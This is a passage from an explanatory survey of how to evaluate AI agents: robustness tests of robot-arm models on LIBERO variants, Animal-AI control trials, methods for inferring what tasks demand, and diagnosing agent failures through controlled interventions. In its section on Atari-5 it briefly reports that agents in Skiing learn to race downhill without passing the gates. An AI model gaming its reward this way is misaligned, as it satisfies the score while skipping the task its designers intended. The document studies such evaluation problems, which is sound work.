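| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The three models look equally capable under the original conditions, but they have different weaknesses. Some of the differences come from the robot's equipment. Three models with a second camera on the wrist still succeeded in 43–67% of runs when the main camera was blacked out, but their success rate fell to almost zero when both cameras were.

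OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of reworded instructions could mean that it interpreted them correctly or ignored them. To find out, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, and the model's score on the Object suite hardly changed. They then asked models for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. At least on these tasks, the apparent robustness came from ignoring the instruction.

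After further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered conditions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a new pose. A lack of varied examples can explain most of the difficulty with camera changes, but these results don't explain why new starting poses remained difficult.

### LIBERO-PRO and a fault in its test

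Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal and the surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% in some of these tests. In one test they removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place. They concluded that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised movements.

Part of this evidence was faulty. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) reports that the released code gave models the original instruction even when the test had changed it. In the tests with a new goal, a model could therefore do exactly as instructed and still fail. The fault did not affect the tests with new positions, because their instructions stayed the same.

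Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected the code and retested π0.5, a successor to π0, with 500 runs for each entry in the table. Success rates are in per cent.

| Suite | Unchanged | Reworded instruction | New appearance | Swapped positions | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
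| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

They also wrote a simple program that read the instruction and received the objects' exact positions. It completed 90 of 100 runs with new goals in the Object suite, while π0.5 completed 11%. This confirms that the corrected instructions reached the agent and that the tasks were possible.

A practised movement usually still works when the instruction is reworded or the object is a new colour, but not when two objects have swapped places or the goal is different. π0.5 did much better on the first two changes than on the last two. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model, which scored 93% with reworded instructions and 72% with altered objects, but 18% with new positions and 21% with new goals.

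To find out what π0.5 did when it failed, people watched 381 runs with altered instructions or scenes. In 69% of them, the arm performed a familiar movement from the original task, another practised task or a mixture of the two. It moved without a recognisable plan in only 4%. In the Goal suite, a new instruction often triggered the wrong practised task, so the model was responding to language without combining it correctly with the scene.

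In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and moved the one now in the target's usual place by 10 centimetres. Each time, the arm adjusted to the new position and picked up that object, although the instruction named the other one. The system could perceive and reach a displaced object, so the failure was in choosing which object to pick up.

A test on a real robot arm suggests that the training data were largely responsible. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained one model on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations across four layouts. When objects were in positions neither model had seen, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matched pairs of layouts raised the number of successes to 35.

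### Newer models and a policy that copies

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its model and 85.7% for π0.5, but it also reports that new camera positions and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) asked how much of the success of vision-language-action models requires anything beyond the training demonstrations. They built a policy that searches the demonstrations for moments resembling the current one, then blends the movements that followed. They used existing networks to compare images and instructions, but did not train the policy itself. It scored 91.7% on LIBERO and 82.4% on 420 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, where it beat seven of the nine vision-language-action models tested.

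A policy that can only blend demonstrated movements is a more demanding baseline than a random agent. If scores are normalised so that this policy gets 0 and perfect success gets 1, π0.5 scores (97.7 − 91.7) / (100 − 91.7) = 0.72 on LIBERO. On the altered tasks, π0.5 scores only (85.5 − 82.4) / (100 − 82.4) = 0.18, and with 420 tasks its three-point lead could be due to chance. High scores on LIBERO-Plus are therefore good evidence that a model tolerates altered conditions, but weak evidence that it can work out a new movement.

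Tasks with swapped positions and new goals are more relevant to that ability, and newer models score higher on them too. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% for its model on these two LIBERO-PRO tests, compared with 11% for π0.5. But the π0.5 figures include only 1–2% for new goals, which suggests the faulty code produced them. The corrected π0.5 results average about 26%, which would reduce the lead from 34 points to 19.

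Stronger disturbances still cause large drops in success. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Average success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Each disturbed run had a matching undisturbed run with the same task and random seed, so the researchers could attribute the overall drop to the disturbance. Two models became almost useless when the instruction contained even a mild distraction, while the other five kept at least 60% of their original success rate.

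### Animal-AI: a laboratory for physical reasoning

Psychologists who study animals have long had to separate the ability they want to test from everything else a task requires. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2019) lists three principles behind such experiments. The animal must already have the basic abilities the task takes for granted, such as moving and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study. The experimenter must remove or control for other ways to succeed, such as following the smell of food through a maze.

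Animal-AI applies these principles to artificial agents. The agent is a ball in a square, walled arena 40 times the ball's width. It sees through a single camera, senses its own speed, and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and gold balls serve as food, while red balls and marked areas of the floor carry penalties. The evaluator can add ramps, tunnels, boxes and opaque or transparent walls, and can black out the camera image by turning off the lights.

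The agent can push objects but not grip them. This removes the need for most of the fine control that makes robot-arm results hard to interpret, but the agent still has to recognise what it sees.

The tests for the first Animal-AI competition, which opened in 2019, fell into ten categories: finding food, choosing between foods, getting around obstacles, avoiding penalties, spatial reasoning, coping with unfamiliar appearances, navigating when the lights go out, object permanence, judging quantities, and causal reasoning, including tool use. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an expanded library that includes the competition's 900 tasks, more than 12,000 on object permanence and more than 260,000 that test basic interaction with the arena.

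### Object permanence and its control trials

Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object after it goes out of sight. In one Animal-AI task, the agent has to stay still while a ball of food drops behind a wall. Once it can move, it has to go behind the wall to get the food.

Finding the food once proves little, because the agent may search behind every wall it sees. An evaluator can use the same arena to test several simpler explanations:

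| Simpler explanation | Control trial | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches behind any wall | Add a second wall and vary which one hides the food | It chooses the correct wall no more often than chance |
| The agent prefers one side | Use mirror images of the same layout | It goes to the same side in both |
| The agent heads for whatever it is facing | Make it turn away before it can reach the food | It succeeds only when no turn is necessary |
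| The agent cannot get around the wall | Make the wall transparent | It fails even when the food stays visible |

With two walls, an agent that guesses will be right half the time. It has about a 2% chance of being right in at least 15 of 20 trials, so a result that good would be reasonable evidence that the agent isn't guessing.

It is difficult to change only one demand of a task. When the wall is transparent, the visible food may draw the agent straight into it, so this version can be harder in one respect than the opaque one. If the agent succeeds with the transparent wall but fails with the opaque one, poor steering is unlikely to be the cause. If it fails with both, the evaluator still cannot tell whether the agent has object permanence.

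### Why the 2019 competition kept its tests secret

Beyret and colleagues let competitors train their agents in any arena they liked but kept all the tests secret until the end. Otherwise, competitors could have trained directly on the test layouts. An agent might have learned to reach the food by turning left at a particular blue wall, without keeping track of where the food was.

Similarly, animal researchers usually want to know what an animal does when it first meets a type of maze, and practice on similar mazes would make the result hard to interpret. Ruling out such practice is stricter than testing on held-out levels, which allows it. The tests are now public, so evaluators who want to rule out practice need new ones.

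### Comparisons with children

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition. The children did significantly better on most tests. The two groups were similar at basic navigation, but the agents were worse at making detours, at working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and at object permanence.

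As a control, the navigation result makes poor steering or vision a less likely reason for the agents' failures on object permanence, though the harder tests may also have required more complicated routes.

Children and agents both did poorly on tool use. Children of this age use tools every day, so their low scores may reflect unfamiliar controls or unclear tasks. Without the children's scores, an evaluator might have attributed the agents' low scores to poor reasoning.

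In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of the agent. The models completed some of the tasks without extra training but did worse than children. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result describes the models of 2024.

### Pairing each test with a control

The same method works for robot arms. The evaluator builds two versions of a task that differ only in the demand of interest, then runs the agent on both from the same starting conditions. Suppose two agents each succeed in 40 of 100 runs when an object starts in a new place:

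| | Familiar place | New place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Agent B | 45 | 40 | 5 |

Agent A can usually handle the object, so its main problem is the new position. Agent B often fails even in the familiar place, and testing it in new positions does little to explain why.

Such pairs are more informative when the tests record more than the final result. The LIBERO-CF tests in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) give the robot a new instruction in a familiar scene and record both whether its gripper touches the named object and whether it finishes the task. Recording both helps distinguish errors in control, such as dropping the right bottle, from errors in choosing the object, such as delivering the wrong bottle.

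Success rates can also fail to reflect a loss of control. In *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), moving the camera reduced π0.5's success rate on the Spatial suite from 98.8% to 69.7%. The robot's movements also typically took about 22% longer and became jerkier, which could matter if it handles glass or works beside people.

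## Working out what an existing environment demands

The designer of a pair of control tasks knows how the two differ, but nobody knows in advance what most environments demand. *Breakout* and online shops were not made to test memory or exploration, so an evaluator has to work out which capabilities each one requires before treating a score as evidence of a capability. The evaluator can read what researchers have written about the environment, train agents on altered versions of it, rate its tasks on written scales, or look for patterns in the scores of many agents.

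### Labels taken from papers

Reading requires the fewest resources of these approaches. Luo and colleagues first searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for titles and abstracts from 2013 to 2025 containing terms such as "reinforcement learning". They then kept only papers that met a minimum number of citations. The minimum was 80 for papers from 2013 to 2016 and fell in steps to 8 for those from 2024 and 2025, which have had less time to be cited.

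A program then looked for papers about environments. It usually excluded papers with words such as "algorithm" or "survey" in the title and kept those with "benchmark" or "simulator". If the title was unclear, the program searched the abstract for a phrase like "we introduce a benchmark". A second search covered work on language models, where researchers often call an environment a dataset.

The result was 2,183 papers. People labelled a core set of more than 200 influential environments in a double-blind procedure, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the other 1,983 papers. The labels cover the eight capabilities and six other features, including what the agent can observe and how it earns rewards. Finally, Luo and colleagues inspected a 5% sample and removed papers they could not classify clearly, which were less than 10% of the total.

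They give no error rate for the model's labels in their account of the procedure. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2 partly for its 85% score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, but answering exam questions is a different skill from judging what an environment requires. A 5% sample of 1,983 papers is also small. If 10 of its 99 labels were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 6% to 18%.

Even a perfect reader could be misled, because a paper records what its authors believe or intend their environment to test, and agents may succeed in some other way. For example, one model hardly needed the instructions that come with LIBERO's Object suite. Labels for whole suites, such as "strategy" for every Atari game, are also coarse. They are useful for shortlisting environments but are a poor basis for explaining an agent's score.

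### Separating perception from learning by reward

A stronger approach is to change one source of difficulty and measure the effect on agents' results. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, did this for Procgen with their Learning Challenge Diagnosticator. It scores each game separately for perceptual difficulty and reinforcement-learning difficulty.

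The perceptual score compares three agents trained on each game with the same rewards but different images. One agent saw the ordinary screen. Another saw only which pixels belonged to objects and which to the background. The third saw each kind of object marked with its own label, consistent from frame to frame. If the marked images help a lot, much of the game's difficulty lies in making sense of the screen.

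Each agent's performance was measured by the area under its reward curve on held-out levels, which reflects both how quickly it learned and how well it eventually played. Suppose the area is 4 with the ordinary screen, 5 with objects separated from the background, and 6 with every object labelled. The improvements over the ordinary screen are 25% and 50%, so the game's perceptual score before rescaling is their average, 37.5%.

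For the reinforcement-learning score, all agents saw the fully labelled images, and the researchers made rewards rarer. An agent received each reward it earned only with probability p, but the rewards it did receive were 1/p times as large. With p = 0.5, an event worth 10 points gave 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The average reward and the best policy stayed the same, but the agent had fewer rewards to learn from. The score is the average change in the area as p falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

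Govindarajan and colleagues rescaled both scores so that the lowest game gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and found four groups:

| | Easier reinforcement learning | Harder reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier perception** | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| **Harder perception** | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, CoinRun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

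The groups make sense for some games. In Plunder, the agent has to shoot objects that match a picture, and telling whether two things are the same is hard for neural networks to learn. In Leaper, colour is enough to identify everything, but the agent has to cross several lanes of traffic and a river to reach its goal. The scores also correlated significantly between two learning algorithms, PPO and the newer PPG, so they do not depend entirely on the choice of agent.

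Heist counts as easier on both scores, yet the agents in Keshari's tests did no better than random play on new Heist levels. The game may be hard for a reason that neither score measures, such as having to collect keys and open doors in the right order. A game can also score low because agents do badly under every condition, so that clearer images or rarer rewards make little difference. "Easier" therefore means only that the game scored low compared with other Procgen games.

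The method also requires access to the game's code and a lot of computing power. Govindarajan and colleagues ran about 450 experiments, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

### Rating demands on a scale

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses 18 scales to rate how much of each capability a task demands. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and three examples for every level. The method separately records the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

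GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings correlated with levels that five people agreed on, at 0.86 on average. The ratings also showed that some of the benchmarks' own labels were wrong. For example, a set of civil service exam questions that was supposed to test logical reasoning also demanded several other abilities.

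To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it should answer about half the questions correctly at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

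This measure is less sensitive than an average score to the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities also gives a prediction. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the second demand is two levels above its ability. For more accurate predictions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a statistical model on the ratings and past results. They compared it with a small language model trained to predict success directly from the text of the question:

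| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The figures show how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The ratings therefore contain information about difficulty, and they carry over to new benchmarks better than the text does.

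But this does not validate every scale. Six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, so a mistaken rating for one ability could go unnoticed if related ratings were correct. All the questions were text, few came from interactive tasks, and the scales do not fully cover navigation. The 15 models tested are also old (the strongest is OpenAI's o1), and the battery contains few questions hard enough for today's best models.

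### What changes for interactive tasks

Much of the difficulty of an interactive task lies in its environment, whereas an exam question usually contains everything that makes it hard. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that, for coding agents, the state of the repository, the tests and the correct solution all improved predictions of difficulty based on the problem statement alone. A rater who reads only "fix the login error" cannot know whether the fault is in one file or ten, so the rater also needs to see the starting state and what a solution involves.

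The agent's choices can change the demands too. An agent that takes a wrong turn on the way to a key may have to remember which rooms it has searched, while one that walks straight there does not. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) therefore derives a task's complexity from records of what agents did, and calculates their success rate at each level of complexity. But records from inefficient agents may make a task look more complex than it is, so raters should include the shortest known solution.

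The harness can also reduce a task's demand on memory, as it would in Memory Length. *Agent psychometrics* models the language model and its harness separately, which helps show how much each contributes. Interactive tasks often give partial scores, so a single 50% threshold would discard information. Statistical models for exam answers that earn partial credit could replace it.

Some tasks that look interactive need little interaction. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a task agentic only if adapting to what happens along the way substantially improves the best performance. An evaluator can test this by comparing an agent that acts step by step with one that has to give its whole answer at once. The result depends on how capable current models are, since a software repair that takes several attempts today may later take only one. Ratings for exploration also depend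 on the agent, because a player who already knows a game's rules does not have to discover them.

### How five Atari games predict the whole suite

Researchers can also compare environments by analysing existing scores, without examining how the environments work. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) wanted to estimate an algorithm's median score on 57 Atari games without training it on all of them. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 of the games.

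Because normalised scores ranged from below zero to many times the human reference, they used a logarithm:

transformed score = log₁₀(1 + max(0, x))

Here x is the normalised score as a percentage. Human-level play, at 100%, gives about 2, and a score ten times higher gives about 3. The researchers then tried all of the roughly 3.8 million eligible sets of five games. For each set, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to the median and checked the prediction on algorithms left out of the fitting.

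The best set of five games was *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*. It explained 98.4% of the variation in the transformed median, with a typical error of about 10%. The seven games in an early paper on DQN explained only 75.6%, with an error of about 39%. Aitchison and colleagues tested their set on four algorithms from a later paper. The estimates were 13–26% too low, but the algorithms were in the correct order except for two that swapped places.

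The five games predict the median score well, but they don't correspond to five capabilities. They poorly predict scores on the games that are hardest to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most algorithms did no better than random play on those games, so the scores varied too little to help predict the median. An agent that explores much better could therefore look ordinary on Atari-5, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing such agents separately on the exploration games.

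Correlations between scores on individual games can suggest what the games share. *Alien* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, which have nearly the same rules, had the most similar scores. *Skiing* had a correlation of about −0.5 with both. It gives all its points at the end, and agents easily learn to race downhill without passing through the gates. This is a good reason to investigate whether *Skiing* makes unusual demands on credit assignment, but the correlation alone cannot show that it does.

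### Relating games to other benchmarks

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) investigates what games demand of language models by comparing eight models' scores on six games with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Models that ranked high in Sokoban also tended to rank high in mathematics and coding. Rankings in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, were closer to those on a language test.

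The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from a weighted sum of the models' scores in five subjects. The table gives the weights for four of the games. The last column is the correlation between the predicted and actual results.

| Game | Language | Physics | Vision | Mathematics | Coding | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
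| *Ace Attorney* | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| *Candy Crush* | 0.68 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| *2048* | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Some weights are plausible, such as the one for language in *Ace Attorney*. The physics weight for *Candy Crush*, which is the game's largest, is less plausible because the player swaps sweets to line up matching ones.

Eight models are too few for this analysis. An ordinary regression with five predictors unrelated to the game would, on average, explain 5/7 of the variation among eight models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, and if the researchers ruled out negative weights, chance would produce a somewhat weaker fit. Even so, correlations of 0.85 or 0.86 are weak evidence that the weights measure what a game demands.

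In a second analysis, *lmgame-Bench* looked for hidden factors behind the scores and linked Sokoban to symbolic puzzles and physical reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such factors can change when researchers add new models, so a label based on them may not last.

### Why correlated scores need not mean a shared ability

Two tasks can have correlated scores because something else improves both. Suppose four agents differ only in how long they trained, and a fifth is a copy of agent C without its memory:

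| Agent | Training steps | Memory game | Shooting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 50 million | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 200 million | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C without memory | 200 million | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Among the first four agents, scores on the two games correlate perfectly, and longer training improved both. But removing the memory sharply lowers the score on one game and leaves the other unchanged, so the games do not both demand memory.

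The same could be true of real benchmarks. Aitchison and colleagues note that the training behind the best Atari results grew more than a thousandfold from DQN in 2015 to the later Agent57. Newer language models also tend to be larger and better trained, which can raise their Sokoban and mathematics scores together.

One experiment in *lmgame-Bench* helps separate these explanations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a simple version of Sokoban. Its Sokoban score rose from 11.3 to 24.2, and its score on a block-stacking puzzle rose from 17.9 to 32.7. Its school mathematics score barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.0, and its score on a database coding test fell from 25.0 to 17.5. What the model learned from Sokoban helped with another planning puzzle, but not with the subjects whose scores correlated with Sokoban scores. However, the mathematics score had little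 room to rise, and training may have improved only some of the abilities that Sokoban requires.

A lack of correlation can also mislead. If every agent fails a task or every agent gets full marks, the scores cannot correlate with anything, whichever capabilities the task requires. *Pong* was a poor predictor of the Atari median, probably because most algorithms reach its maximum score.

### Adding or removing the capability

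A capability label should therefore pass a direct test. If a task demands the capability, agents should perform better when given help with it and worse when they lose it. Both effects should be larger than in a similar task without the demand, because changes such as deleting an agent's history can disrupt the agent in other ways. For memory tasks, Tao and colleagues check only whether help improves performance.

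Govindarajan and colleagues tested their perceptual scores in a similar way. They trained a network on video from seven Procgen games to predict how each frame would change into the next, which taught it to pick out moving objects. This network helped agents more in games with higher perceptual scores (rank correlation 0.79). CLIP, a general-purpose image network, did not help, so the scores seem to reflect how hard it is to pick out objects more than how hard the games are visually in general.

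Agents also received extra rewards for intermediate steps in Heist, Leaper and Maze. Performance improved in all three games, and the improvements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reinforcement-learning scores. But without ties, a rank correlation across three games can only be ±0.5 or ±1, so the calculation must have counted repeated runs separately. Three games are still too few to establish the pattern.

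*lmgame-Bench* is another example. Its perception module reads the board from the game's software and gives it to the model as text. Its memory module supplies recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Game and model | No module | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
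| *2048*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| *2048*, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

The results for o4-mini support labelling Sokoban as a test of perception when the model has to read the board from an image. GPT-4o's scores of zero are uninformative because some other weakness may have prevented it from using the help.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that memory is essential for planning in *2048*. The memory module only raised GPT-4o's score from below that of random play, about 100, to slightly above it. Gemini, which already did better than random play, did not improve. The module's lessons also came from o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's gain may reflect o3's advice rather than memory.

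A complete test includes both changes and a control task. Suppose a maze has the label "memory". At the start, the agent sees one of four door codes. It then walks to a locked door and has one attempt to enter the code. In the control version, the door is open. The evaluator runs an agent 100 times under each condition and counts the successes:

| | History deleted | Normal | Code always visible |
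|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 21 | 55 | 80 |
| Open door | 82 | 85 | 86 |

The results justify the maze's label. Deleting the history reduces successes by 34 when the door is locked but by only 3 when it is open, a difference of 31. Keeping the code visible adds 25 successes with the locked door and 1 with the open door, a difference of 24. The margin of error for each difference is about 16, so either is unlikely to be due to chance. The 21 successes without a history are also close to what guessing would produce, since an agent that reaches the door 82 times and guesses among four codes should be right about 20 times.

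If deleting the history had reduced successes by 34 in both versions, the agent would have been using it for something other than the code, such as finding its way. If keeping the code visible had helped but deleting the history had made no difference, the agent would probably have had no useful memory of the code. The evaluator should then repeat the deletion with an agent that normally remembers the code.

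## Diagnosing why an agent fails

Once an evaluator has checked which capabilities each task requires, they can use an agent's scores to build a capability profile. The profile shows where the agent does badly, but the evaluator needs further experiments to find out why.

### Four agents and their profiles

In bsuite, an agent's score for a capability is the average over all experiments with that label. Osband and colleagues compared four agents, whose designs were known in advance:

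| Agent | How it explores | Carries information between steps | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Takes every action at random | No | Low throughout |
| DQN | Takes an occasional random action | No | Good on basic tasks, very poor on exploration and memory |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Follows one of several value networks for a whole episode | No | Close to DQN's, but much better on exploration |
| Recurrent actor-critic (A2C) | Draws actions from the probabilities in its learned policy | Yes | The only one above random on memory, usually below both DQN agents elsewhere |

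DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learn in much the same way and differ mainly in how they explore, so that is probably why their exploration scores differ. The recurrent agent differs from DQN in at least two ways: it has a recurrent network, and it learns a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Its memory score almost certainly comes from the recurrent network, but its lower scores elsewhere could come from either difference. Running the same actor-critic agent without recurrence would help to show which. If its memory score fell to the random level and its other scores stayed low, the learning method would be the more likely cause of the low scores.

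Even the memory score needs interpretation, because the agent's cutoff at 30 steps came from the length of its training sequences. The design of a commercial language model is mostly secret, so the evaluator has to infer the cause of a failure from the model's profile, and many causes could produce the same profile.

### Why averages mislead

Averaging an agent's scores over the tasks labelled with a capability works when each task depends mainly on one capability. Most tasks outside diagnostic suites need several, so a failure lowers the score for every capability on the task's label, including any that didn't cause it.

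Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on each of three tasks, and rates their demands on a scale from 0 upwards:

| Task | Exploration demand | Memory demand | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Only task C tests exploration, so the exploration average is just the agent's score on that task, 20%. Tasks B and C both test memory, and the agent averages 23% across them. Judging by this profile, the agent appears to be about equally bad at both.

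Comparing the tasks suggests that memory is the agent's main problem. Adding the memory demand, from A to B, cuts successes from 86 to 26, while adding exploration, from B to C, cuts them only to 20. Poor memory also lowers the exploration score, because C, the only exploration task, needs memory too.

### Measurement layouts

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of comparison into a general method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. The evaluator specifies a measurement layout, which is a statistical model of how a task's demands and an agent's abilities together determine the chance of success. A program then finds the abilities that best explain all the results.

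A simple layout for the three tasks is:

P(success) = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the agent's abilities in exploration and memory, and d₁ and d₂ are the task's demands on them. The function σ turns the margin between ability and demand into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.88 when the ability is 2 points higher and 0.12 when it is 2 points lower. Multiplying the two probabilities prevents a strong ability from making up for a weak one. Tasks where it can make up for a weak one would require adding the margins before applying σ.

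Tasks A and B have the same exploration demand, so dividing one result by the other removes exploration from the calculation:

σ(a₂ − 3) / σ(a₂) = 26 / 86 = 0.30, which gives a₂ ≈ 2

Tasks B and C have the same memory demand, so memory drops out:

σ(a₁ − 3) / σ(a₁) = 20 / 26 = 0.77, which gives a₁ ≈ 4

With these abilities, the formula predicts success rates of 0.98 × 0.88 = 0.86 on task A, 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.26 on task B and 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 on task C, which match the results. The agent is therefore much better at exploration than at memory, although the averages did not show this.

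A hundred runs per task leave considerable uncertainty. The results are compatible with a memory ability between about 1.4 and 2.6 and an exploration ability of about 2.7 or higher. They set no upper limit on exploration because no task demands more than 3. Bayesian methods produce such ranges directly, and evaluators can use wide ranges to decide which tasks to add.

Burden and colleagues applied measurement layouts to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI competition and to 30 synthetic agents on a set of object-permanence tests. The method can work with a single agent's results, whereas factor analysis needs results from many agents. Measurement layouts also use every task, while ADeLe's ability measure uses only selected questions.

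But the result depends on the layout. If task C also required the agent to read small print and the layout had no term for vision, the program would attribute vision failures to exploration. An evaluator can check for such mistakes by predicting the agent's success on tasks not used in the fitting. Good predictions support the layout, though two layouts with different abilities may predict equally well.

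### Changing one thing at a time

An inferred ability is still a summary of past results. To test an explanation, the evaluator has to intervene.

Suppose a language-model agent in an online shop has to buy a shirt in the size that the customer named at the start, and it buys the wrong size. The agent may have misread the page, the harness may have dropped the customer's message before the agent reached the checkout, or the agent may never have opened the size menu. Before running any tests, the evaluator writes down which change should restore success under each explanation: replacing the screenshot with the page's text if the agent misread the page, repeating the size just before the purchase if the message was lost, or opening the menu in advance if the agent explored too little. The evaluator then makes each change separately, starting from the same state and leaving everything else alone.

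Some failures have more than one cause. If the agent misreads the page and has also forgotten the size, correcting only one of these faults may leave the success rate at zero. When no single change helps, the evaluator should test changes in pairs before rejecting the explanations behind them.

A change can also help for a reason other than the one being tested. For example, repeating the size may work because any reminder brings the agent back to its task. A suitable control is to repeat a different detail of the same length, such as the delivery address. If that helps just as much, the agent had not simply forgotten the size.

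### Alchemy: perception, exploration or inference?

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) used this approach on agents that had to work out hidden rules by experiment. The agent has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. A potion can change a stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent collects the points by dropping the stone into the cauldron.

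An episode has ten trials of one minute each. The "chemistry", which determines the value of each stone and the effect of each potion, stays the same within an episode and changes between episodes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but some regularities hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. An agent that has learned this during training can test the red potion and infer what the green one does.

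Because the researchers wrote the rules that generate the chemistries, they could also build players to compare the agents with:

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which infers the chemistry as well as the evidence allows | 284.4 |
| VMPO agent, 3D game | 156.2 |
| VMPO agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
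| IMPALA agent, 3D game | 140.2 |

The random heuristic uses no knowledge of the chemistry. It picks a stone, applies potions at random until the stone is worth 15 points, then moves to another. On a scale where this heuristic scores 0 and the ideal observer scores 1, VMPO's normalised score is (156.2 − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7) = 0.08.

The agent may have failed because it could not see or handle the objects well enough. The symbolic version keeps the same hidden rules but gives the agent a list of the features of every stone and potion, and the agent acts by naming a stone and the container to put it in. VMPO's score hardly changed in this version, so poor vision and clumsy movement cannot be the main reason for its low score. They could still hold back a better agent, because an agent that does not understand what it sees gains little from seeing it more clearly.

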